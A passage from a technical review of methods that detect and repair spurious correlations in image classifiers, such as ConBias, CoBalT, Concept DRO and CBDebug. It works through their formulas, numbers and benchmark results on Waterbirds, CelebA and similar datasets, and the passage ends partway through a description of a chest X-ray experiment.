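DISC needs a trained classifier to score a concept. A more direct approach is to count how often each concept appears with each class and change the training data until the counts match. If 60 cats and 10 dogs appear with beds, the training data should include more dogs with beds, regardless of what a particular classifier has learned.

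Counting also works when the test images have the same skew as the training images. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) points out that the classifier's mistakes don't reveal the shortcut in this case. But counting can flag a concept that is a real feature of the class, or one that the classifier never used.

### Generating the missing combinations

*Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called ConBias. It represents a dataset as a graph with a node for every class and every concept. An edge links two nodes if the classes or concepts they represent appear in the same image, and its weight is the number of such images. A clique is a set of nodes that are all linked to one another, such as "landbird", "beach" and "ocean". ConBias uses cliques to look for combinations of concepts that occur with every class but more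 often with one than another.

Let n_y(m) be the number of images of class y that show every concept in the combination m. The number of images that class y lacks is then

gap_y(m) = max over classes k of n_k(m) − n_y(m)

ConBias generates this many new images of class y with those concepts. It starts with the largest combinations and updates the counts for the smaller ones as it goes. Here is an invented example with 100 cats and 100 dogs:

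| Concepts in the picture | Cats | Dogs | New dog images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed and curtain | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Bed, with or without a curtain | 60 | 10 | 15 |
| Curtain, with or without a bed | 50 | 15 | 0 |

The 35 new images of dogs with both objects raise the number of dogs with beds from 10 to 45 and the number with curtains from 15 to 50, so ConBias only has to add 15 more dogs with beds. If it had started with the single concepts, it would have added 50 dogs with beds, 35 with curtains and then 35 with both. That would have made 120 new images instead of 50, and there would have been 95 dogs with beds, compared with 60 cats.

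Equal counts don't fully break the link. The data now has 150 dogs, 60 with beds and 90 without, and 100 cats, 60 with beds and 40 without. A picture with a bed is equally likely to show either animal, but a picture without one shows a dog 69% of the time. The bed would be uninformative if the same percentage of pictures in each class had one, which would take 125 new pictures of dogs on beds in total.

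This problem disappears when two concepts are exact opposites. If "land" and "water" were the only concepts in Waterbirds, ConBias would add 3,442 waterbirds on land and 873 landbirds on water. Each class would then have 3,498 images on land and 1,057 on water, but nearly half of the data would be synthetic.

A more serious problem is that counts don't show whether a concept is spurious. Every defining feature of a class is imbalanced. Pointed ears, for example, are more common among cats than among dogs. The 64 concepts that Chakraborty and colleagues used for Waterbirds include "beak", "wing", "duck", "seagull" and "pelican". ConBias only considers concepts that occur with every class, which should exclude some of these, but a single caption that mentions a seagull in a picture of a landbird would be enough to include "seagull". The same requirement excludes the strongest shortcuts. If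 no dog ever appeared with a bed, ConBias would ignore "bed".

The method also requires reliable annotations of which concepts are in each image. Assuming that these exist is a much larger demand than assuming that the class labels are correct, although Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the two assumptions are no different. Waterbirds has 4,795 class labels for training, but 64 concepts would require about 307,000 yes-or-no judgements. Chakraborty and colleagues took the concepts for Waterbirds from existing captions, which may not mention everything in the picture. When Choi and Lim used two captioning models to identify the backgrounds in Waterbirds, the F1 scores (which combine precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum) were only 0.37 and 0.57.

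The number of combinations can also grow exponentially with the number of classes and concepts. Sixty-four concepts have about 18 quintillion possible combinations, of which 679,120 contain one to four concepts. Chakraborty and colleagues limit the cliques to four concepts and report that running time was not a problem with this limit.

### What the generated images achieved

ConBias uses Stable Diffusion to generate a picture of the required concepts and CLIP to check that they appear in it. It then cuts a bird out of a training photograph and pastes it on top. This keeps the bird sharp, whereas DISC's blending fades it. But Sagawa and colleagues also made Waterbirds by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so the new images probably resemble the test images more closely than they would if the dataset were made of ordinary photographs. Cutting out an object also requires its outline, which all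 three test datasets provide.

In UrbanCars, the classifier must tell urban cars from country cars. In each class, 95% of the training cars have a matching background and 95% have a matching object nearby, such as a fireplug or a cow. In COCO-GB, the classifier must tell men from women in photographs where everyday objects such as skateboards appear more often with men. The table shows accuracy on test images that go against these links. CutMix pastes patches of one training image into another, RandAug applies random transformations, and ALIA generates images from prompts written by a language model.

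| Training | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | COCO-GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9% | 40.5% | 51.9% |
| CutMix | 45.6% | 39.3% | 51.2% |
| ALIA | 48.2% | 42.5% | 52.4% |
| RandAug | 60.2% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| ConBias | 69.3% | 52.9% | 51.4% |

These are averages, not worst-group results. The Waterbirds column covers landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so the worst-group accuracy of ConBias can't be higher than 69.3%. The ERM result is surprisingly low. Sagawa and colleagues' converged ERM network scored at least 60.0% on every group, so it must have averaged at least that on these two. Some of the 24-point gain may come from a weak baseline.

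Much of ConBias's gain also depends on how it makes the images. When Chakraborty and colleagues used InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits the whole photograph, instead of pasting in birds, accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 69.3% to 60.5%. That is about the same as RandAug, which uses no concepts, but still well above ALIA, which used the same editing model. Choosing images by concept counts therefore seems better than asking a language model for variety.

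On COCO-GB, ConBias made no clear difference. To match ALIA, the researchers added only 260 images to a training set of 32,582, far too few to even out the counts. Adding more images helped up to about 1,000, but accuracy fell beyond that. They suspect that many synthetic images make the training data too unlike real photographs.

UrbanCars has two planted shortcuts, so it is a useful test of whether counting combinations of concepts is worthwhile. In a separate comparison, ERM had 40.4% accuracy on the conflicting images. Adding images for the backgrounds alone raised this to 51.9%, and adding images for the objects alone raised it to 47.3%. Adding both kinds of image, but never with both shortcuts in one picture, gave 51.3%. The full method reached 53.2%, so most of the improvement came from single concepts, which are easy to count.

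Repairing one shortcut can also make another worse. Chakraborty and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when only the object was unusual for the class. The drop was 21.5 points for ERM and 18.4 for ConBias, but 23.2 when the new images covered the two shortcuts separately. When the background and the object were both unusual, accuracy fell by 54.8 points for ERM and 41.4 for ConBias. Chakraborty and colleagues call the ConBias drop the smallest, but their table shows a smaller one, 38.0 points, for the version that balanced only the backgrounds.

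### Separating real features from skewed surroundings

ConceptScope tries to solve two of ConBias's problems, its need for annotations and its confusion between shortcuts and real features. It finds concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild CLIP's internal vectors from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of thing, such as sand or a turtle's shell, and the strength of its response shows how much of that thing is in the image.

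Choi and Lim then use CLIP to measure how well an image x matches the name of its class y. Calling this P(y | x), they hide the region that shows concept c, and then hide everything else:

N(c, y) = average of P(y | x) / P(y | x without c)

S(c, y) = average of P(y | only c) / P(y | x)

N is high if the class is hard to recognise without the concept, and S is high if the concept is enough on its own to recognise the class. Concepts with an unusually high average of N and S count as real features. Among the others, a concept counts as a bias if its average strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean. A sea turtle's shell should count as a real feature, and sand should count as a bias. About 75% of the leatherback turtles in ImageNet are on beaches and 15% are underwater.

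The rule has two weak points. If CLIP associates sea turtles with beaches, hiding the sand will lower the match, and the rule may treat sand as a real feature. The bias threshold also compares a concept with other concepts in the same class, rather than with the same concept in other classes. If grass were equally common behind cats and dogs, it could count as a bias for both, even though it would not help tell them apart.

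ConceptScope did well at finding known shortcuts. Choi and Lim retrieved the ten test images that most strongly showed each suspected bias and checked how many really contained it. On Waterbirds and CelebA, all of them did, and two error-based methods matched this score. On NICO++, where each class has its own typical setting, 73% to 74% of the images contained the bias, compared with 60% to 67% for the best error-based method. They did not use these findings to retrain a classifier, so it is unknown how much their cleaner list would improve the repair.

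### Balancing parts of images that have no names

*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoBalT, a method that doesn't need a list of words. It learns to divide images into recurring parts, then samples the training images so that no part is tied to one class.

1. An encoder turns each patch of the image into a vector.
2. The patches divide their attention among a few "slots", which compete for them. The bird's patches may end up mostly in one slot and the trees in another. Each slot's vector is a weighted sum of its patches.
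3. CoBalT matches each slot to the nearest of K vectors in a dictionary. All images with a slot matched to the same entry share a concept.

The network learns the parts without part labels. Two copies of it receive different crops of the same image, and one learns to reproduce the other's grouping of patches and choice of dictionary entries. Another loss term keeps the slots different from one another. An image usually belongs to several concepts because it has several slots.

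The second stage trains an ordinary classifier on a new selection of images. To fill each place in a batch, CoBalT picks a concept c at random, then a class y, and then an image of that class with that concept. If T(c, y) is the set of such images, the probability of picking class y is

p(c, y) = w(c, y)^λ / Σ_k w(c, k)^λ, where w(c, y) = 1 / |T(c, y)|

and λ is a setting that controls the strength of the correction. Arefin and colleagues describe the aim as an even representation of the classes within each concept. As printed, the formula overshoots this aim. Once CoBalT has picked a class, it draws a single image from it, so the size of the class has no further effect, and λ = 0 would already give each class an equal chance. The formula would balance the classes at λ = 1 only if w were the weight of each individual image. The difference is large for a concept that matches the water backgrounds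 in Waterbirds, with 184 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds:

| λ | Share of landbirds, formula as printed | Share of landbirds, w as a weight for each image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 85% | 50% |
| 2 | 97% | 85% |

Arefin and colleagues used λ = 2 for Waterbirds and UrbanCars, which reverses the skew under either reading. They followed earlier advice to increase λ when the groups are hard to separate. The advice makes some sense, because a discovered concept that mixes land and water would hide part of the imbalance. But a higher λ also reuses the exceptions many times. If a concept matched the land backgrounds exactly, at least 98% of the draws would come from the same 56 waterbirds. For Waterbirds, the researchers also used strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which presumably helped to prevent the network from memorising those images.

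CoBalT trains without group labels. It can also choose when to stop training without them, either by using average validation accuracy or by treating each combination of class and discovered concept as a group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with average accuracy and 89.0% with the class-concept groups, compared with 62.6% for ERM. The choice mattered more on CelebA, where the results were 81.1% and 89.2%, compared with 47.7% for ERM. On UrbanCars, CoBalT beat SPARE, an earlier method that uses group labels for validation, by about three points.

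Dictionary size also affects accuracy. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 74.4% with 4 entries and between 86.7% and 88.3% with 8, 12 or 16. Too many slots can also hurt, because they split objects into small pieces. The method works best when concepts occupy separate regions, as a bed and a cat do. Arefin and colleagues suggest that the benefit on CelebA is more limited because gender and hair colour share the same face.

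Because CoBalT's concepts have no names, it is hard to check what it is balancing. If one of them is a bird's webbed foot, the sampling will favour landbirds that the clustering assigned to that concept by mistake, and the classifier will learn to rely less on a real feature. To find and remove that concept, someone would have to work out what each dictionary entry stands for from the regions it highlights. Arefin and colleagues acknowledge that the link to human concepts is weaker, but note that the regions help somewhat.

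Names also make it possible to act on one concept without changing the others. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a system that generates its own concept names from images. On nearly 30,000 photographs of skin lesions, it produced names such as "orange circular marker" for the coloured patches that often appear beside benign lesions. Inserting a patch made the classifier misclassify 74.9% of the malignant lesions it had got right without one. Removing images with these concepts and retraining only the final classifier reduced this to 59.9%.

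The improvement is modest for such a direct repair. The filter found 83.4% of the images with artefacts, so about one in six remained. If nearly all of those are benign, a patch still predicts "benign" as reliably as before, though in fewer images. The researchers also used labels for the patches to decide which concepts to filter, rather than relying on the concepts' names alone.

### Starting from pictures of a suspect

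*Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework called Concept Correction for cases where the user already suspects a shortcut but has no labels for it. The user supplies pictures of the suspected concept, which can come from a search engine or an image generator and don't need to show the classes. For a cat-or-dog classifier, 50 pictures of beds and 50 of other furniture might be enough.

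The version they test, Concept DRO, first trains a network with ERM. It uses the network's features to fit a concept activation vector that separates the two sets of pictures, then measures the cosine similarity between this vector and every training image. A Gaussian mixture model divides the similarities into a high cluster and a low one, and images in the high cluster count as having the concept. Combining this guess with the class label gives four groups for cats and dogs, and Concept DRO trains a new network on them with GroupDRO. The validation images go through the same grouping process, so choosing the final network needs no group labels either.

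The results below are worst-group accuracies. GEORGE, another method that infers its groups, clusters the ERM features within each class and then applies GroupDRO to the clusters.

| Method | Information beyond class labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 54.9% |
| CoBalT, stopped by inferred groups | None | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| Concept DRO | 100 generated pictures | 88.8% | 88.0% |
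| GroupDRO | Group labels for all training and validation images | 89.9% | 88.9% |

Concept DRO came within about a point of GroupDRO on both datasets, although its group labels contained many errors. On Waterbirds, the labels' precision averaged 76.3% and their recall averaged 83.9%. Results for the small groups can be much worse than these averages. If Concept DRO mistook 10% of the landbirds on land for landbirds on water, it would add about 350 wrong images to a group with only 184 true members. Yang and colleagues don't report the figures for each group, but the final accuracy suggests that GroupDRO can work well despite many such errors.

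The method is less tolerant of poor example pictures. For the main result, Yang and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for bamboo, broadleaf trees, ocean and lake, the same backgrounds Sagawa and colleagues used to build the dataset. Yang and colleagues also tried vaguer prompts.

| Source of the example pictures | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset itself | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| Prompts close to the dataset | 88.5% | 87.9% |
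| Less specific prompts | 80.1% | 87.2% |
| General prompts | 53.1% | 75.6% |

The researchers conclude that the method is robust to the quality of the pictures, but the last row shows that this doesn't hold for Waterbirds. Concept DRO did almost ten points worse than ERM when the prompts specified only a land or water background. A user who suspects the background but doesn't know what it looks like could therefore end up with a worse classifier, and would need group labels to find out. The number of pictures matters less. With just four, Concept DRO still beat GEORGE on both datasets, and with 40 it was competitive with methods that use validation labels.

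### When the classifier never used the concept

A skew in the data doesn't always affect the classifier. Suppose cats appear with curtains more often than dogs do, but the curtains are small and blurred, and the network never learns to detect them. Evening out the counts would still require more images of dogs with curtains.

Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, try to find such cases by comparing the data with the network. Their tool, BAGEL, uses CLIP to estimate what share of each class shows a concept. It then trains a simple classifier to predict the concept from the output of one of the network's layers, and averages the predictions over each class. For a network that distinguished red foxes from kit foxes, "grassland" was common in the data but scored below the threshold in the layer they examined.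 They interpret this as a bias in the data that the network had not fully learned.

A low score is more informative than a high one, because later layers are unlikely to rely on a concept that is barely detectable in an earlier layer. A high score shows that the concept can be detected in the network, but as Chorna and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the network uses it for its decisions. BAGEL also marks concepts that seem more common in the network than in the data, such as "forest" for the foxes, but this could be an artefact of how the simple classifiers weight images. They give equal total weight to images with and without the concept, so a classifier that had learned nothing would predict about 50% for every image. The default threshold is also 50%, so a rare concept could cross it even if the network had learned nothing about it.

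Skewed surroundings seem to affect accuracy in general. Choi and Lim tested 34 networks on ImageNet's validation images, which they divided by how strongly each image showed the real features and the biased surroundings of its class. Among images with strong real features, accuracy was lower when the usual surroundings were weak. But unusual pictures may also be harder for other reasons, and the result doesn't show which surroundings a given network relies on.

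The drawback of correcting a harmless imbalance depends on the method. ConBias uses up synthetic images on it, and the COCO-GB results suggest that adding too many of them to a dataset lowers accuracy. A user with thousands of skewed combinations would have to choose which ones to even out, and the size of the gap is a poor guide if the network ignores the concept.

Resampling adds no artificial images but makes less use of the real ones. Take 1,000 training images in two equal classes, with a concept that appears in 90% of one class and 10% of the other. The four groups then have 450, 50, 50 and 450 images. If each group supplies a quarter of the training draws, the effective sample size is

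1 / Σ (0.25² / n_g) = 360

where n_g is the number of images in group g. In terms of random error, the reweighted data is worth about as much as 360 equally weighted images. That may be a good price for removing a shortcut, but the classifier pays it even if there was no shortcut to remove. CoBalT's results on ImageNet-9, a nine-class test with altered backgrounds, suggest that the price can be small. Its accuracy on the original images was 97.9%, the same as for ERM. The benefit was small too, with an increase from 79.2% to 80.1% when the backgrounds came from randomly chosen images.

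Concept DRO should be the least affected of the three by a poorly chosen concept, because GroupDRO weights groups by their loss rather than their size. If curtains make no difference to the classifier, dogs with curtains will have about the same loss as dogs without them, so GroupDRO should favour neither group much. This works only if the groups match the concept, and the groups produced by the general prompts for Waterbirds evidently did not.

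Balancing concepts that a classifier ignores may still be worthwhile. A network retrained to stop using one shortcut may rely more on another, as Khani and Liang's did on earrings. A concept that made no difference at first could therefore matter after retraining, and testing only the original classifier would not reveal this.

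## Letting a person or a language model choose the concept

Methods that rely on error rates, gradients or counts can mistake a legitimate feature, such as a dog's floppy ears, for a spurious one. A person who knows what a dog is can tell that the ears are part of the animal and a bed isn't. Some methods therefore ask a person or a language model which concepts are spurious, and use statistics only to act on the answer.

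CBDebug, by Enouen and Galhotra, does this for concept bottleneck models, in which a final layer h, usually linear, receives only an image's scores for m concepts:

φ(x) = (c₁, …, c_m), ŷ = h(c₁, …, c_m)

Anyone can see directly which concepts the classifier uses and how much weight it gives each one, whereas DISC has to estimate a concept's influence from gradients.

Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on two such models. In Post-hoc CBM, the concepts are words or phrases, CLIP supplies the scores, and the linear layer uses roughly 10 to 30 of the concepts. PIP-Net learns about 100 to 200 concepts of its own. Each is a type of image patch without a name, so a person judges it by looking at the ten training patches that activate it most.

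### Who marks the concepts

Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts, two for each of three trained copies of a model. Their instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of wolves in snow. For the text concepts, they also said that the researchers had added some possibly spurious candidates. The students therefore knew what kind of fault to look for, which a user in practice might not.

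The students mostly agreed about patches, with average agreement of 97.9% on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift. On text concepts, it was only 51.4% and 44.8%, respectively. Enouen and Galhotra don't define the measure. If it is the share of concepts on which two students gave the same answer, the text figures are about what they would get by guessing at random between two answers. The figures are less alarming if the measure is the overlap between the two students' lists of rejected concepts.

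Words are more ambiguous than image patches, which at least show what the network responded to. For example, one of the leading concepts for "cat" was "mouse", which could mean a toy, an animal or a computer mouse.

GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, also judged the text concepts. Its prompt defined a concept as spurious if it is not a physical attribute of the object and may accompany the label only because of how the data was collected. The language model received the concept's name and the classification task, but no images and no information about the classifier. It rejected more concepts on average than the students did. A name is enough to judge "harbor" in a bird classifier, but not an ambiguous word like "dotted" in a skin-lesion classifier.

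Showing the judge some images may help. For each category in *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025), the researchers looked at heat maps for five random training images, consulted Wikipedia and ChatGPT, and decided whether an attribute belonged to the main object. They could answer "unsure", and they treated only attributes marked "no" as spurious. But they made all these judgments themselves, so there is no measure of whether other people would agree.

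The list of concepts should also be short enough for a person to check. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds a concept bottleneck from the features of a sparse autoencoder, adding one feature at a time. Each new feature is the one that best explains the remaining difference between the bottleneck and an ordinary "teacher" classifier. The result uses a few dozen concepts instead of thousands. If the teacher relies on beds, a feature for beds should be added, because the bottleneck has to imitate the teacher's predictions. Stammer and colleagues suggest that checking the list could catch shortcuts, but they don't test this or repair a classifier.

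A person can also make choices based on knowledge that a statistical score doesn't include. Enouen and Galhotra describe an expert who keeps a spurious concept because its correlation with the label will hold wherever the classifier is used. However, CBDebug's users see only the concepts that the current model has learned to use. If they reject "lake", the bank may still contain "water", which they won't see if the model doesn't use it.

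### From marked concepts to image weights

CBDebug next turns the rejected concepts into labels for the training images. If the user rejected "beach", "lake" and "forest", the list vᵢ contains image i's scores for those three concepts. These lists replace the background labels that GroupDRO requires. They can be noisy, but nobody has to annotate the images.

The method then uses permutation weighting, which Arbour and colleagues introduced in 2021, to weaken the link between the scores and the class:

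1. Pair each image's scores vᵢ with its class yᵢ.
2. Make a second copy of the pairs and shuffle the classes, so that scores and classes no longer go together.
3. Train a classifier η to estimate the probability that a given pair came from the shuffled copy.
4. Give each training image the weight

uᵢ = η(yᵢ, vᵢ) / (1 − η(yᵢ, vᵢ))

A waterbird with a high score for "forest" is rare in the original pairs but fairly common in the shuffled ones. If η gives it a probability of 0.9, its weight is 9. An image whose pair is equally common in both sets has a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 1. CBDebug fits η on four fifths of the data and applies it to the remaining fifth, for each fifth in turn, to keep η from memorising the images it weights. It also averages the weights over five shuffles.

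With a perfect η, the weight would be

u = p(y) p(v) / p(y, v)

The ideal weight for a pair of class and background is the frequency the pair would have if class and background were independent, divided by its actual frequency. For Waterbirds, the group sizes are enough to calculate these weights. The last column below gives the average weights that CBDebug produced from the choices of one randomly selected user.

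| Group | Training images | Ideal weight | Average weight in CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Among landbirds, the images on land have a total weight of 3,498 × 1.1 = 3,848 and those on water 184 × 2.9 = 534, so the share on land falls from 95% to about 88%. Among waterbirds, the totals are 398 and 634, so the share on land rises from 5% to about 39%. The difference between the classes shrinks from 90 percentage points to about 49. With the ideal weights, both shares would be 74%.

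So background and class are still strongly linked in the reweighted data. One likely reason is that scores for a few words capture the background imperfectly, especially if the user missed some relevant words. The estimate η is imperfect too. Using ten folds instead of five raises the average weight of waterbirds on land to 8.3, but it also raises the weight of waterbirds on water to 0.7, so the shares barely change.

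Weighting can't help when there are no exceptions. If every waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, the ideal weight would be p(y), which is the same for every image in a class. The rarer class would count for less, but the background would still predict the label perfectly.

### Blending in the rejected concepts

A few images with very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also changes the images with low weights, which are mostly the ones that fit the shortcut. The probability of changing image i is

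pᵢ = ((u_max − uᵢ) / (u_max − u_min))^γ

where γ is 2 for most datasets and 5 for ISIC. Suppose that the weights run from 0 to 20. With γ = 2, an image with a weight of 0.6 has a 94% chance of being chosen, and one with a weight of 7.1 still has a 42% chance. With γ = 5, the chances are 86% and 11%. A higher γ therefore protects the exceptions better, but it also reduces the amount of blending overall.

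For Post-hoc CBM, CBDebug blends the training image with a concept picture in a fixed ratio of 75% to 25% and keeps the label. The training image therefore always makes up most of the result, unlike in DISC. PIP-Net has no words to look up, so CBDebug pastes patches that represent the rejected concepts into the image.

A weakness of CBDebug is that it can blend any rejected concept into an image, whatever the image's class. In Enouen and Galhotra's example, it blends bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water, which is what the repair needs. But if the user also rejected "lake", it could blend a lake into the same picture. DISC avoids this by working out which class each concept favours.

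Suppose the average strength of "water" is 0.95 among waterbirds and 0.05 among landbirds, and CBDebug blends every image. Both classes gain the same amount of water on average, while the original backgrounds fade to 75% of their strength. The difference between the classes only falls from 0.90 to about 0.68, so blending alone should do little to break the link between water and waterbirds. Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge that their method treats a concept as spurious for the whole task and doesn't handle concepts that are spurious for only one class.

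### What the students' choices achieved

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. The ± values are standard deviations, over three random seeds for the original models and over the six students' sessions for the rest. MetaShift here is the indoor/outdoor task, with 2,738 training images from COCO.

| Method | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
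|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 |
| Deletion alone | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 |
| Deletion, then ordinary retraining | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 |
| Mixing alone | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 86.3 ± 4.5 | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 55.6 ± 3.3 |
| Reweighting alone | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 |
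| Both (CBDebug) | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |

On Waterbirds with Post-hoc CBM, the whole gain came from reweighting. Mixing alone did not change the score, and adding it to reweighting lowered the score by 3.7 points, a meaningless difference given the wide spread. The improvement over the original model is much larger than chance would explain, but an individual user can't count on it because the standard deviation is 16 points. One session could easily end near 36% and another near 68%.

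The two models also differ in what CBDebug can change. Post-hoc CBM keeps the CLIP backbone frozen and retrains only the linear layer. That layer can give "hooked seabird beak" more weight, but it can't learn to detect beaks better, and from blended pictures it can learn only how CLIP's scores respond to added scenery. For PIP-Net, CBDebug fine-tunes the whole network for 30 epochs, so the altered images can change the features. With PIP-Net, the combination did better than either part on Waterbirds, although the lead over mixing alone is less than twice its standard error.

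Enouen and Galhotra also compared CBDebug on PIP-Net with three other repairs. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that penalises the network for responding to rejected patches, got 71.6% on Waterbirds, about the same as the original. Just Train Twice got 71.7%. Learning from Failure, which needs no user feedback, reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. With the students' feedback, CBDebug scored about four points higher than Learning from Failure on one dataset and about one point higher, well within the spread, on the other.

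### What the language model's choices achieved

Using GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge let Enouen and Galhotra add two more test sets. They used only Post-hoc CBM, with three random seeds. The ISIC column shows AUROC, and the other columns show worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 3.7 |
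| Deletion alone | 2.5 ± 1.1 | 79.6 ± 12.7 | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 41.7 ± 16.9 |
| Deletion, then ordinary retraining | 38.0 ± 5.5 | 83.0 ± 2.2 | 22.2 ± 5.9 | 37.7 ± 5.9 |
| Mixing alone | 32.9 ± 6.7 | 84.4 ± 4.8 | 38.9 ± 12.6 | 18.6 ± 8.1 |
| Reweighting alone | 61.9 ± 15.8 | 84.1 ± 5.2 | 53.3 ± 5.3 | 52.6 ± 5.2 |
| Both (CBDebug) | 58.3 ± 6.0 | 87.5 ± 2.8 | 51.3 ± 3.9 | 58.0 ± 11.6 |

The language model did at least as well as the students on Waterbirds and slightly worse on MetaShift, though both differences are small compared with the spreads. For everyday objects, a cheap text-only model seems to be a reasonable substitute for a graduate student. Neither can replace an ornithologist or a dermatologist, and no such expert took part.

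On CelebA, the model improved on the worst group but did worse on other people's pictures, and average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The repaired model's leading concepts for dark hair still included odd ones, such as "granite", "mirror" and "house".

Mixing cut the AUROC on ISIC from 39.3% to 18.6%. A score this far below 50% suggests that the classifier relied on the artefacts more than before. Enouen and Galhotra set γ to 5 on this dataset because generated pictures of textures look very different from medical photographs. Combining mixing with reweighting gave 58.0%, but the standard deviation is 11.6 points, so it's unclear from three runs whether the mixing helped. On Waterbirds, varying γ between 1 and 10 gave worst-group accuracies between 58.3% and 62.5%, with no sign that more blending is better.

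### Why deletion can make things worse

A user can delete a concept from a concept bottleneck model without any training by setting the concept's weights to zero. On Post-hoc CBM, however, this lowered worst-group accuracy on every test set with a reported figure, and it lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 76.2% to 19.9%.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model answers "waterbird" when

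2 × water + 1 × seabird beak − 1.5

is above zero, and that each concept is either present (1) or absent (0). A waterbird on water scores 1.5, which is correct, and a waterbird on land scores −0.5, which is wrong. Without the water term, both score −0.5, so the model now misses every waterbird. The beak would be enough to recognise them if the constant were −0.5, but the constant still has the value it had when water was contributing to the sum. Refitting the layer would correct this.

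A layer refit on the same skewed data can start using a related concept that nobody rejected. After ordinary retraining on Waterbirds, "water" and "bamboo" were among the leading concepts.

Deleting concepts worked better for PIP-Net, raising its worst-group accuracy by about 2.5 points on both datasets. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because PIP-Net has far more concepts, so enough useful ones remain.

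Deletion can also work well when nobody has fitted a final layer to the skewed data. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports that removing background concepts from CLIP's image vectors improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, accuracy rose from 6.23% to 18.8%. This classifier is zero-shot, meaning it compares each image vector directly with the vectors for the class names. It has no trained weights that depend on the deleted concept, so deletion can't leave behind a constant as it did in the example.

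Deleting concepts inside a network requires choosing where to delete them. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports a test that switched off sparse-autoencoder features in one layer at a time. Worst-group accuracy was 77.78% beforehand and ranged from 76.11% to 85.56% afterwards, across the first nine layers and several autoencoders. Choosing the best combination of layer and autoencoder requires images with group labels, which makes the method much less convenient.

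There can be too many candidates for a person to judge. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes 4,096 directions in the weights of CLIP's last four layers, using up to five concept phrases for each. GPT-5-mini rates each description from 1 to 5 for how strongly it relates to background or location, and the method switches off every direction rated 3 or higher. Because 3 is the middle of the scale, the method could easily switch off a direction that mixes seabirds with coastlines and lose useful information about the birds.

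Another option is to screen the concepts before fitting the classifier. *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (2024) looks for words that correlate strongly with the class labels. On the ImageNet-Opener test, it found "can", the known shortcut, and excluded five visual concepts similar to it, leaving 42 of the original 47. Excluding similar concepts makes it harder for the classifier to use a near-synonym instead. On MetaShift, the words it found included "bed", "couch", "bike" and "bench", and also "leash", which the dataset's makers had not planted.

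Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, an established procedure for text classifiers in which a person inspects a classifier's sparse-autoencoder features and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the task. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated version to stop a classifier of people's professions from using a spurious signal. This version trains a probe to predict the spurious signal, switches off the features that contribute most to the probe, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It replaces the person's judgment with labels for the spurious attribute, so it can test whether an autoencoder separates concepts cleanly, but it can't discover a shortcut that nobody has labelled.

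### A language model that reads chest X-ray features

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a harder job than reading a list of words. They wanted a classifier to detect a collapsed lung without relying on the chest drain that treats it. They trained it on 576 X-rays with both the disease and a drain and 576 with neither. No training image showed one without the other, so neither reweighting nor DISC would have any exceptions to use.

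They first trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on the outputs of RAD-DINO, a network for chest X-rays, and kept the 120 features that best separated patients with the disease from those without it. Claude Opus 5.5 then described what each feature highlighted and scored it from 0 to 10. When asked in one prompt whether a feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, it gave 24 features a score of at least 8. It flagged 38 features when asked in a second prompt only whether each marked a spurious cue rather than evidence of the disease, and these included electrode leads, printed text and image borders as well as drains.

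The flagged features served to sort a separate set of 600 X-rays. Within each diagnosis, Fel and colleagues took the 40% of images that activated the features most and the 40% that activated them least, and used the average difference between the two sets as the concept direction v. The classifier is a linear layer with weights w, and in its simplest form the new training objective is

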